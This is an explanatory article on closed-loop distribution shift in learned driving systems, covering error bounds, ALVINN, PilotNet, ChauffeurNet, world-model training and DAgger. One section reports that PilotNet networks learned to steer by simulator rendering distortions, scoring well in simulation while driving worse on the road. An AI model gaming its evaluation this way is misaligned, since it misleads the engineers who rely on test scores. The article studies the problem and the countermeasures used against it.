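# Closed-loop distribution shift: how learned modules change the inputs their neighbours receive

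## How a module's output returns as its input

Closed-loop distribution shift occurs when a learned software component's outputs change what the whole system does, and this changes the inputs that the component or its neighbours receive. The standard case is a robot or automated vehicle, where the software moves a camera and the camera's position determines the next picture. Engineers usually measure a component's accuracy on recordings of earlier drives, which show only the places where the driver went. New software may take the vehicle elsewhere, in which case the accuracy figure applies to inputs the component no longer receives.

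### From camera image to steering wheel and back

A *module* is a part of such a system with its own inputs and outputs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes four main modules in the classical driving system, which run in sequence. Perception takes sensor data and finds objects, drivable areas, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. Prediction uses these to forecast where each road user will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses the forecasts to produce a trajectory for the ego vehicle, the one the software drives. Control turns the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

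The signal that one module passes to another is an *interface*, and it is usually narrow. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), perception typically passes a detected object to the rest of the system as a bounding box and a class label, without the surrounding scene. Narrow interfaces let engineers replace one module without rebuilding the others and trace a fault to its source. An error in one module can still spread to the modules downstream, according to the same survey. In a moving vehicle, the error also spreads back upstream, because it changes how the vehicle moves and therefore what its sensors record next.

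Suppose a car is driving at 15 metres per second in the middle of a straight lane, and perception places the lane's centre 20 centimetres too far to the left. Planning produces a path that bends gently left, and control turns the wheel to follow it. If the car ends up pointing one degree left of the road, it moves sideways at about 26 centimetres per second. The next camera image is then taken from a slightly different place and angle. With 800 pixels across a 90-degree field of view, one degree of heading shifts the far end of the road by about 7 pixels. Perception now has to find the lane centre in an image that would not exist if its first estimate had been right. If it is accurate on such images, the car will return to the middle within a second or two. But if its training drives all kept to the middle, its second estimate may be worse than its first, and the car will go further left.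 A driver in the next lane may also move away from the drifting car, which changes the inputs to prediction.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes the loop with three functions. The vehicle's state $x$ (position, heading, speed) and its environment $w$ (road, light, weather) determine the perception output $h(x, w)$. The controller $g$ turns that output into a command, and the vehicle's physics $f$ turns state and command into the next state:

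$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\; g(h(x_t, w))\big)$$

$x_{t+1}$ depends on the output of the perception function $h$, and $h$ takes $x_{t+1}$ as its input one step later. In a full driving system, $g$ includes prediction and planning.

Some driving software takes its own previous action as an input, so an output can also return without passing through the physics. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light from recordings of a human driver. In the recordings, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, because a person who is braking usually keeps braking. The learner relies on this pattern and scores well on the recordings. But when it brakes once by mistake on the road, that action becomes an input at the next step, and the car keeps braking.

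### Recorded drives and live ones

The rule that turns observations into actions is the system's *policy*, whether programmers wrote it, a network learned it, or some of each. An *open-loop* test runs a module on recorded data, so the next frame reflects the original driver's steering, whatever the module outputs. An open-loop test of the mistake above would count one error of 20 centimetres, and the next frame would show the car back in the middle of the lane. In *closed loop*, the module's outputs act on the vehicle and so affect later inputs. The survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* calls it a fundamental gap that developers usually train driving policies on samples with no connection in time, although each action in driving influences later observations.

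The *state distribution* is how often each situation occurs when a given policy runs. Spencer and colleagues define it as an average over time. If $\rho_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, then over $T$ steps

$$\rho_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_\pi^t .$$

Every policy has its own $\rho_\pi$, and a recording is a sample from the distribution of the policy that made it.

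*Covariate shift* is a change in how often each input occurs while the correct output for each input stays the same. For a lane detector, an image taken half a metre left of centre has the same correct output whoever steered the car there, so a new driving policy that spends more time off-centre causes covariate shift. Weather causes it too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists four origins: faults in hardware or software, conditions such as rain or fog beyond what designers expected, unbalanced sampling during data collection, and use in a new domain, such as a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) gives snow, fog and night as examples. Leaving the vehicle's own steering out of the four origins is a real omission, because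 the list is meant for systems that steer.

Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a shift exogenous when its causes lie outside the deployed model and endogenous when decisions based on the model cause it. In their hospital examples, an ageing population is an exogenous shift because it changes the patients whatever software the hospital runs. A triage model can change which patients arrive, which is an endogenous covariate shift because the relation between symptoms and illness stays the same. They also describe an endogenous concept shift, in which a model flags a patient as likely to return after discharge, staff intervene, and the patient stays well. The intervention has changed the relation between the patient's features and the outcome.

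*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. Its example is a recommender system that alters users' tastes, or drives some users away, through its choice of content. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) borrows the term for a language model that summarises passages of a book, then summarises the summaries, and so on up a tree. Each round of training changed the lower summaries, so the higher levels received text unlike anything in their earlier training. The researchers expected the effect to be worse higher up but did not measure it systematically. Strictly, this is a chain rather than a loop, because the top summary never alters the book.

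In practice, the main difference is that an engineer's work on an outside shift does not change the shift. Collecting more night images does not change the night. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "closed-loop distribution shift" for cases where the engineer's work does change the inputs. For example, an engineer might calibrate a robot's obstacle detector on sensor data recorded under one policy. The calibrated detector outputs different boxes, so the planner chooses different paths. The robot then views obstacles from positions that the calibration data did not represent, and the statistical assurance from the calibration no longer holds.

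### What a logged error rate implies elsewhere

Suppose a module gives the wrong output on a fraction $e$ of logged inputs. Let $P$ be the distribution of logged inputs, $Q$ the distribution of inputs under a new policy, and $B$ the set of inputs on which the module is wrong. Under covariate shift, $B$ stays the same, but its probability changes from $P(B) = e$ to an unknown $Q(B)$.

The total variation distance $TV(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one set of inputs. Since $B$ is such a set,

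$$Q(B) \le e + TV(P,Q).$$

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) credits the original theorem to Ben-David and colleagues in 2007. The distance in the survey's version is twice as large because its definition includes a factor of two. That version also has a term for disagreement between the old and new correct outputs, which is zero under covariate shift.

A second bound uses the ratio of the two densities. If no input is more than $C$ times as frequent under $Q$ as under $P$, then neither is the set $B$, and

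$$Q(B) \le C\,e .$$

Spencer and colleagues use the same kind of ratio to compare the states that a learner visits with those of the expert it copies.

Suppose $e$ is 1% and camera frames are of two kinds, those taken at the lane's centre and those taken near its edge. The new policy changes the share of each kind but not the mix of frames within each kind.

| Edge frames in the log | Edge frames under the new policy | Distance $TV$ | Ratio $C$ | Bound $e + TV$ | Bound $C e$ |
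|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 0.20 | 5 | 21% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.049 | 50 | 5.9% | 50% |
| none | 5% | 0.05 | infinite | 6% | none |

In the first row the ratio gives the better figure, and the module can reach it. If all its errors fall on edge frames, it is wrong on one edge frame in five, and a fifth of 25% is 5%. In the second row the distance gives the better figure. A module that is wrong on every edge frame and a few centred ones has a new error rate just under 5.9%. In the last row the log contains no edge frames, so the ratio is infinite and the second bound sets no limit. Spencer and colleagues treat this as the hard case of imitation, in which the expert never visited some of the states the learner reaches.

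The distance bound is often much too high. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) explains that the bound allows errors on any set of inputs, though a particular kind of model may be unable to err on most such sets. Redko and colleagues add that nobody can estimate the distance from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. The usual replacement compares $P$ and $Q$ only on sets where two models of the chosen type could disagree. For model types of limited complexity, engineers can estimate this restricted distance from unlabelled samples of both distributions.

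In a closed-loop system, the sample from $Q$ is hard to get because its inputs do not exist until the new policy runs, either on the road or in a good simulator. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem. An error rate is also an average, so it leaves out the order of errors. A lane detector that is wrong on 5% of frames may do no harm if those frames are scattered over an hour, but the same number of wrong frames in a row on one bend can take the car off the road. In a loop, early mistakes can also make later ones more likely, so the number of mistakes can grow faster than the number of steps.

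### Two modules that pass and a car that leaves its lane

A small invented example has the whole problem in it. Let $x$ be a car's offset from the lane's centre in metres. A steady push, such as a crosswind, adds 0.1 m at every step, and the steering removes $k$ times the perceived offset $y$:

$$x' = x - k\,y + 0.1$$

The recorded driver perceived the offset correctly and steered with $k = 0.5$. Starting from the centre, that driver's car goes to 0.1 m, then 0.15, then 0.175, and settles at $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ m, where the steering cancels the push. The log therefore holds no offset above 0.2 m. Engineers train a perception module on this log. The module is exact for offsets up to 0.3 m and outputs 0.3 m for anything larger, so its error on the logged data is zero.

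Another team designs a gentler controller with $k = 0.2$, perhaps for passenger comfort, and tests it in a simulator that supplies the true offset. The car settles at $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ m, which is within the safety limit of 0.8 m, so the controller passes too. The two teams then put their modules into one car.

| Step | Recorded driver | New controller, true offset | New controller, learned perception | Perceived offset in the last case |
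|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| 5 | 0.194 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.197 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.446 | 0.536 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.200 | 0.486 | 0.776 | 0.300 |
| 17 | 0.200 | 0.489 | 0.816 | 0.300 |

Up to step 5 the combined car moves exactly as the simulator predicted. From there the perceived offset stays at 0.3 m whatever the real offset is, so the steering removes only $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ m per step while the push adds 0.1 m. The car drifts outward by 0.04 m per step, with nothing in the loop to stop it, and crosses the limit at step 17.

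The same perception module is harmless with the old steering. At 0.5 m off-centre, $k = 0.5$ would remove 0.15 m per step against a push of 0.1 m, so the car would come back. The drift starts only when $0.3k$ is smaller than 0.1, or $k$ is below one third. The controller fails its own test only when $0.1/k$ exceeds 0.8, or $k$ is below one eighth. A controller with $k$ between one eighth and one third therefore passes its test but leaves the lane when combined with this perception module, which also passes its own test.

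The two bounds help neither team much. Of the 18 positions from step 0 to step 17, 15 lie beyond 0.2 m, where the log has no data. The total variation distance is therefore at least 15/18, or 0.83, so the first bound allows an error rate of 83% or more. The true rate is 13 in 18, about 72%. The density ratio is infinite, so the second bound sets no limit. Calculating these figures also requires running the two modules together first.

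Safety engineers partly address this with *contracts*. A contract pairs a condition on a module's inputs (the assumption) with a property of its output that holds whenever the condition is met (the guarantee). Hodge and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which engineers derive each component's requirements from those of the system and verify them under stated assumptions. A contract that guaranteed exact perception only for offsets up to 0.3 m would have ruled out a controller that heads for 0.5 m. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) go further in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, arguing that roboticists should consider how competently the whole robot handles unfamiliar data, whereas machine-learning research tends to study the learned model in isolation.

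The failure also occurs when a learned module estimates position from images. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) had a simulated vehicle follow a fixed course in the driving simulator CARLA, using dashboard images to estimate its position. One perception module was a convolutional network that needed about 30,000 training images, and another matched each image against a database of about 200 images with known positions. Two standard controllers, one designed to minimise average squared error and the other to minimise the worst deviation, drove the vehicle away from the training data until perception and control both failed. Controllers designed to limit how far perception errors could move the vehicle kept it close to the training data. The simulated vehicle was a point that accelerated as commanded, so the experiment isolates the loop but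 omits most of what makes a car hard to steer. Dean and colleagues warn more generally that if engineers collect data with one controller and use the data to build another, the observations shift between the two, and any statistical guarantee has to account for that shift.

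## ALVINN and PilotNet: synthetic off-centre views

Dean and colleagues kept their simulated vehicle close to its training data by changing the controller. In an older method, engineers change the data instead, taking images from a drive down the middle of the road and altering them so that the car appears off-centre. They pair each altered image with steering that would bring the car back to the centre. The method is almost as old as neural-network driving, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

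### What a good driver's recording leaves out

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to copy an expert's recorded actions. Its weakness in driving comes from the expert's skill. Someone who drives well corrects a drift of 10 centimetres before it reaches 80, so the recording has thousands of frames near the lane's centre and perhaps none near its edge. A network can match every recorded action without seeing an example of steering back from the edge, so its output there is an extrapolation that training has not tested.

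Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University met this problem while building ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. His 1988 paper *ALVINN* describes a first version trained on 1,200 computer-drawn road images. A drawn image can put the vehicle anywhere on the road, so including examples of recovery took no extra work. But the images took about six hours to generate, and real roads differed from them. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a network trained on drawings of gentle curves went wrong on the sharper curves of the test road. Pomerleau wanted the network to learn from live camera images while a person drove. The 1988 paper had already warned that such a network would also need examples of returning to the road's centre after a mistake.

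### Five minutes of training on the road

His solution from 1990 appears in full in Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network had 960 inputs, one for each pixel of a 30 by 32 image, then 5 hidden units and 30 outputs that ranged from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove, the computer repeated this cycle:

1. It reduced the latest camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and noted the driver's steering direction.
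2. It made 14 altered copies of the image, each with a random sideways shift of up to 1.25 metres and a random rotation of up to 6 degrees. Pomerleau knew where the camera sat relative to the ground, so perspective geometry gave the new view.
3. It calculated a new steering direction for each copy.
4. It put the 15 new examples into a buffer of 200, replacing 15 old ones. Each new example displaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so a long straight could not push all the bends out of the buffer.
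5. It adjusted the network's weights once, using all 200 examples.

The network needed about 50 cycles, which took five minutes at 4 miles per hour. In that time the vehicle covered roughly half a kilometre and recorded 50 original images, from which the computer made 750 examples.

For step 3, Pomerleau assumed that the driver was steering towards a point a fixed distance ahead, and that the correct direction from a shifted position was the one that led to the same point. If that point lies at distance $D$ and at an angle $\alpha$ from the vehicle's heading, the circular arc that reaches it has curvature

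$$\kappa = \frac{2\sin\alpha}{D}.$$

If the van steers towards a point 7 metres ahead on a straight road, the distance Pomerleau had used in 1988, a sideways shift of 1.25 metres calls for a turn with a radius of about 20 metres. If the van also points 6 degrees away from the road, the radius falls to about 13 metres. No person ever drove these corrections, so the network was copying a formula when it learned to steer from off-centre views.

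The companion paper describes a variant that uses only sideways shifts, seven to each side in steps of 25 centimetres, and a different rule for replacing examples in the buffer. The computer replaced the 10 examples on which the network already did best and 5 others chosen at random. The random replacements stopped bad examples from accumulating when the driver briefly steered wrongly.

After training, the van drove at up to 20 miles per hour, its mechanical limit, on a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. It drove up to half a mile at a time, until it reached a dead end or a difficult junction. Neither paper reports a run without the altered copies, so ALVINN's results do not measure how much the copies contributed.

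On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, ALVINN learned to drive well in one direction but swerved from side to side when the van came back the other way. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road itself. The network had relied on the ditch, which was now on the left. The altered copies could not have prevented this, because shifting an image moves the ditch and the road together, so the ditch was as good a guide to the correct steering as the road was in all 15 versions of each image.

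### PilotNet's side cameras and flat ground

NVIDIA revived the method with far more data and a much larger network, later named PilotNet. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) used about 72 hours of human driving. The left and right of three cameras behind the windscreen supplied real images from two off-centre positions. For other positions and for all rotations, the software altered the image from the nearest camera. It drew the sizes of these changes from a normal distribution with twice the spread the team measured in human drivers. Each altered image came with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds.

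An exact change of viewpoint needs the distance to everything in the picture. The team did not have this, so it treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above as infinitely far away. The geometry is then simple. Let the camera be at height $h$ with focal length $f$ in pixels. A ground point $Z$ metres ahead and $X$ metres to the right appears in column $u = fX/Z$, at a distance $v = fh/Z$ below the horizon. If the camera moves $d$ metres to the right, the point's new column is

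$$u' = \frac{f(X-d)}{Z} = u - \frac{d}{h}\,v .$$

Each row of pixels slides sideways in proportion to its distance below the horizon, so the unknown $Z$ drops out. The result is exact for a flat road but wrong for anything standing on it. The base of a lamp post slides further than the points above it, so the part below the horizon leans with slope $d/h$. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a viewpoint shift of half a metre, that part of every post leans by about 18 degrees, however far away the post is.

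The network needed rotated training images as well as shifted ones. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that they first tested it on a small wheeled robot, the Husky, because they did not yet have a car that a computer could steer. They had trained it with shifts but no rotations, and the robot followed a path for a few tens of metres before drifting off. The team suspected that the robot could recover from being beside the path but not from pointing away from it. After they added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path.

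In 2016 the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical local drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns between roads, and covered 10 miles of a motorway without intervention. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, 98% meant that a person had to step in every five minutes. By 2020, the best version averaged about 500 km between takeovers on motorways, away from splits and merges, and one road trip of 1,300 km needed a single intervention. The training data had also grown enormously by then, so shifted views cannot explain all of the improvement.

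### Steering by the distortion

To test new versions, NVIDIA built a simulator from recorded drives. At each step, the simulator took the recorded frame nearest to the simulated car and altered it to fit the car's position, using the same flat-ground method as in training. For years, a better score in the simulator meant better driving on the road. But in mid-2019, the simulated distance between failures kept rising while the real car became less stable.

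Some recordings accidentally included lane changes, and networks that had learned only to stay in lane followed them perfectly. This was a clue that the networks were using the distortion in the images, since the view of the road gave no sign that the human was about to change lanes. In training, they had learned to respond to altered images by steering back to the human's trajectory, exactly where the distortion vanished. A network could therefore score well by steering towards undistorted images, for instance by turning until the lamp posts stood upright, but real camera images contain no such cue. Bojarski and colleagues call this strategy "cheating" and found it even on artificial flat scenes with no posts, where the cue was a pixel-level effect that people cannot see.

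They devised a direct test. A person drove the same motorway twice, once near the lane's left edge and once near its right, and the network then drove in simulators built from each recording. A network that follows the road should end up in the same place both times. If the human kept a distance $b$ to either side of the centre, and the network's average positions were $y_L$ and $y_R$, their score reduces to

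$$\frac{|y_L - y_R|}{2b}\times 100\%.$$

If the human had driven a metre to each side, a network that drove half a metre left in one simulation and half a metre right in the other would score 50%. Many of NVIDIA's networks scored higher.

The main countermeasure was to train the networks to aim for the lane's centre, which human labellers marked in the recordings, instead of the driver's own path. Drivers wander by about 20 centimetres around the centre, so an undistorted image no longer coincided with the correct position. Scores fell below 5%, and the networks drove well on the road. The team also chose at random which of its cameras supplied each training image, which varied the distortion for a given position. The distortion still carries some information about the shift, but is now a worse guide than the lane itself. The new target requires a correct path that people can mark without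 reference to what the driver did, which exists for lane keeping but may not for overtaking.

The episode also shows that the usual advice to test in closed loop is not always enough. NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator still gave the wrong ranking because it rendered images with the same method used to produce the training data.

### Shifting boxes instead of pixels

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from Google's self-driving sister company Waymo, avoided image distortion by working at the interface between perception and planning. Its network received a top-down drawing of lanes and traffic lights, with other vehicles as boxes, and output a trajectory. Such a scene can be redrawn exactly with the car in a different position. A network trained only to copy human driving, even about 60 days of it, would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

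ChauffeurNet created examples of recovery by altering recorded trajectories. It moved a trajectory's midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the heading there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new midpoint and the original ends. The second half of the curve demonstrates how to return. It discarded curves too sharp to drive and gave the rest a tenth of the weight of real examples, so that the network would not learn to swerve. Some altered trajectories hit other vehicles or left the road. It kept these and added penalties for collisions and off-road driving, because the real recordings contained no crashes. For some training examples, it switched off the reward for copying, so that only the penalties applied.

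Each version then drove through 20 simulated variations of a start on a curve, off-centre and badly aligned. The version without altered trajectories never recovered. The version with them recovered in half of the runs, the slower ones. Adding the penalties and putting less weight on copying let it recover in all 20. In another 20 variations with a parked car, most versions collided about half the time and the final one 10% of the time. On 10,000 recorded examples, however, the plain copying network had a lower open-loop error than the final version, so selecting by that error would have favoured the network that never recovered from the off-centre start.

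The altered drawing still has the boxes that perception produced from the original position. If moving the car half a metre to the left would have hidden a cyclist behind a van, or made the detector misjudge a distance, the drawing does not include that error. ChauffeurNet therefore learned to recover from its own displacement with perception held fixed.

### From warped images to generated ones

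A video-game simulator can render any viewpoint without distortion. Müller, Casser and colleagues (2018), in *A Photo-Realistic Simulator for Computer Vision Applications*, report that purely visual driving fails there without added shifted views. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, gave their simulated car a second camera that moved to a random nearby position at every step. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre. The overall driving score rose from 43 to 49, a difference within the spread between training runs. In an earlier version that received only commands such as "turn right", the extra camera did not improve the share of the route completed. Cars that also received points along the lane's centre, about 30 metres apart, often recovered by steering towards the nearest point, which could mean cutting a corner.

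For recorded drives, developers first replaced the flat ground with an estimated distance for every pixel. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), from comma.ai, which makes the openpilot driver-assistance system, reports that the distance estimates were noisy, hidden areas had to be filled in, and headlights and reflections looked wrong at night. The useful range of shifts was typically under 4 metres. The errors still grew with the size of the shift, so the network could still exploit them. To counter this, comma.ai added random noise to the image features during training, which limited the features to about 700 bits. This left little room for them to carry subtle rendering errors to the steering part of the network alongside the position of the lane.

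The next step was a learned *world model*, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's new position. comma.ai's version had 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings. It also received one second from later in the recording, so it could generate a drive that ended where the human's had. From any position the policy reached, the same model predicted a path to that later point, which served as the policy's training target. Without the later second, the predicted paths did not lead back. Unlike adding shifted copies to a recording, this method lets the policy's own steering determine which off-centre images it trains on.

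Goff and colleagues compared three training methods in MetaDrive, a separate simulator that none of the three had used for training:

| | Recorded drives only | Distance-based rendering | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Trajectory error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

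The method with the lowest error on recordings drove worst. The world model did no better than distance-based rendering in these tests, and the argument for it is mostly that it should improve with more data. In about two months of use by 500 drivers, openpilot was engaged for 52% of the distance with the world-model policy and 48% with the other. This shows that people were willing to use both, but it is weak evidence about safety, and a conventional system controlled the speed.

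World models introduce their own errors. When Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways move of half a metre, the generated images showed a smaller one, so the policy trained on a narrower range of views than the commands implied. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), training inside a learned model reduces the need for real-world interaction but makes the result sensitive to the model's accuracy and bias. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after trial-and-error training in a world model, though this is the company's own simulation result.

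Neural reconstruction, the other main replacement, fits a three-dimensional model to a recording of a real place and renders new views from it. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot to drive in such scenes. Their training data still included 70,000 recorded frames, shifted by up to a metre and rotated by a few degrees. The original openpilot scored zero in 247 of 433 test scenes. Training on recordings, including the shifted frames, reduced this to 91, and further training on the policy's own simulated drives reduced it to about 35. The training on recordings also gave the network route directions, which the original lacked, so the shifted frames account for only part of the gain.

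### The range nobody chose and the drivers who never react

How far the synthetic views need to extend depends on other modules. In the earlier example of two teams, perception was exact up to 0.3 metres and the car drifted out of its lane. Suppose the perception team adds shifted images and extends the exact range to 0.4 metres. The new controller then removes $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ metres per step against a push of 0.1, and the car still leaves its lane, at step 28 instead of step 17. To keep the car in its lane, the range has to reach $0.1/k$, or 0.5 metres for this controller. The perception team cannot calculate that range without knowing $k$, and a later change to the controller can make it too small. Asking an expert to label the states that the learner reaches avoids having to guess the range, but requires running the learner first.

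Even generous limits leave some deviations uncovered. Gao and colleagues give their policy no recovery path when the car is more than 5 metres from the reference path or more than 60 degrees off its heading. Shifts along the road are also harder to synthesise than shifts across it. A car half a metre off-centre needs a slightly different picture of the same scene, but a car that has been going too fast for three seconds may be 10 metres further on, past the range in which distance-based rendering works, with a different gap to the vehicle ahead.

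A neighbouring driver might react to a swerve, but the altered recording shows the neighbour driving on as before. Goff and colleagues call this the counterfactual problem. The other vehicles in Gao and colleagues' reconstructed scenes also repeat what they did in the recording. comma.ai's world model can in principle generate a reaction, but it is also given a second of recording from further ahead, which pulls the scene back towards what actually happened. This may matter little for lane keeping, since the correct action is usually to return to the lane whatever the neighbour does. In a merge, however, a human driver might have braked to let the car in, while the replayed driver holds speed and leaves no gap. Bansal and colleagues expected merging to need simulated traffic and trial and error.

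## Super Tux Kart and DAgger: compounding error in imitation

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches, and tested it on a racing game. They argued for it by first calculating how badly plain behaviour cloning can fail.

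### One wrong action in a thousand

Suppose a learner copies an expert for $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for every step spent off the road. On the states that the expert visits, the learner chooses a different action on a fraction $e$ of steps. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run. Then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 e .$$

Ross and colleagues credit this bound to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. To derive it, start the learner and the expert from the same state. They pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that this happens at step $t$ is at most $e_t$, the learner's error rate at step $t$ on the expert's states. After that, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case, each of the remaining steps costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert. The extra cost is therefore at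 most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T \cdot Te .$$

This is the mathematics of *compounding error*, the growth of error over time because each mistake leads to inputs on which the policy is less accurate. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10, although the learner makes only 0.1 mistakes per run on the expert's states. The actual cost depends on how those mistakes fall:

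| Mistakes on the expert's states | Runs with at least one mistake | Largest extra cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first step | 10% | 10 |
| A separate 0.1% chance at every step | 9.5% | 4.9 |
| On every step of a few runs | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The first row reaches the bound, so no better bound is possible from $e$ and $T$ alone.

In driving, most mistakes add less cost than this because a competent driver could correct them. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the cost of each step is the car's distance in metres from the lane's centre, and one wrong action leaves the car 0.4 metres off. If the expert halves that distance at every step, the extra cost is $0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \dots$, which stays below 0.8 however long the drive is. On a mountain road without a barrier, $u$ could be close to $T$.

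If $e$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T e .$$

Ross and colleagues' proof starts with a run that the expert controls throughout, then hands it to the learner one step at a time, from the first step onward. Each handover changes the cost by at most $u$, and only if the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state the learner has reached by itself. With the numbers above, all 100 handovers together add at most $0.1u$. This is far below 10 if every mistake is easy to correct, but it is 10 again if $u$ is 100. However, an error rate of 0.001 is much harder to achieve on the learner's own states than on the expert's.

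### The algorithm and its guarantee

DAgger gets training data from those states by repeating a short cycle:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy.
2. In round $i$, let the expert choose each action with probability $\beta_i$ and the current learner choose it otherwise. Normally $\beta_1 = 1$, so the expert drives alone and the first round is plain behaviour cloning.
3. Run this mixture for one or more drives of $T$ steps.
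4. Record the expert's action for every state on the drive, including those where the learner was in control.
5. Add these pairs to the dataset and keep everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy on the whole dataset.
7. After $N$ rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

In the simplest version, the expert never drives after the first round and only supplies labels.

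The guarantee comes from online learning, a branch of theory about repeated choices. In each round, an algorithm picks a policy and only then sees the loss function that scores it. Its *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and a *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret tends to zero, even if an adversary chooses the loss functions. Ross and colleagues define the loss in round $i$ as the error on the states that policy $i$ produces. The average over rounds is then the average error of the policies on their own states, and for the simplest version

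$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\text{error of policy } i \text{ on its own states}\big) \;\le\; e_N + \gamma_N ,$$

where $\gamma_N$ is the regret and $e_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds together. At least one policy is no worse than the average, so its error on its own states is at most $e_N + \gamma_N$. The proof never has to model how steering changes the next image, because it treats that feedback as the adversary. Training on all the data so far is a known no-regret method, called Follow-the-Leader, if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point).

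The final theorem guarantees that after roughly $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, some policy in the sequence has a cost that exceeds the expert's by at most $uTe_N$ plus a constant. With only a few drives per round, the number of rounds the proof requires grows as $u^2T^2$. The proof also assumes an expert who can label any state and a place where the learner can safely drive badly. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not directly cover the networks in today's vehicles. If no policy of the chosen type can match the expert on all the collected states, $e_N$ may be large, and the guarantee still holds but is of little use.

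The same approach would fix the earlier car, whose two modules were tested separately. If engineers record the true offsets on the drive that failed and retrain perception on them, the new module can be exact for offsets up to 0.8 metres, and the car settles at 0.5 metres. They do not need to know the controller's strength $k$, though they may have to record and retrain again whenever it changes.

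### Twenty laps of Star Track

Super Tux Kart is a racing game similar to Mario Kart. Ross and colleagues used a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. When it does, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. The learner computed a steering value as a linear function of the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image. It updated the steering five times a second while the kart drove at a fixed speed. A human expert supplied the correct steering. There were 20 rounds of one lap each, and each lap gave about 1,000 data points.

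Plain behaviour cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps. Most of those laps were very similar and did not help the learner recover from its mistakes. With SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among policies from different rounds, the kart still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. That is far fewer rounds than the theorem requires, since a lap has about 1,000 steps. The test used the training track, so it shows that the kart learned to recover there, but not whether it could recover on other tracks.

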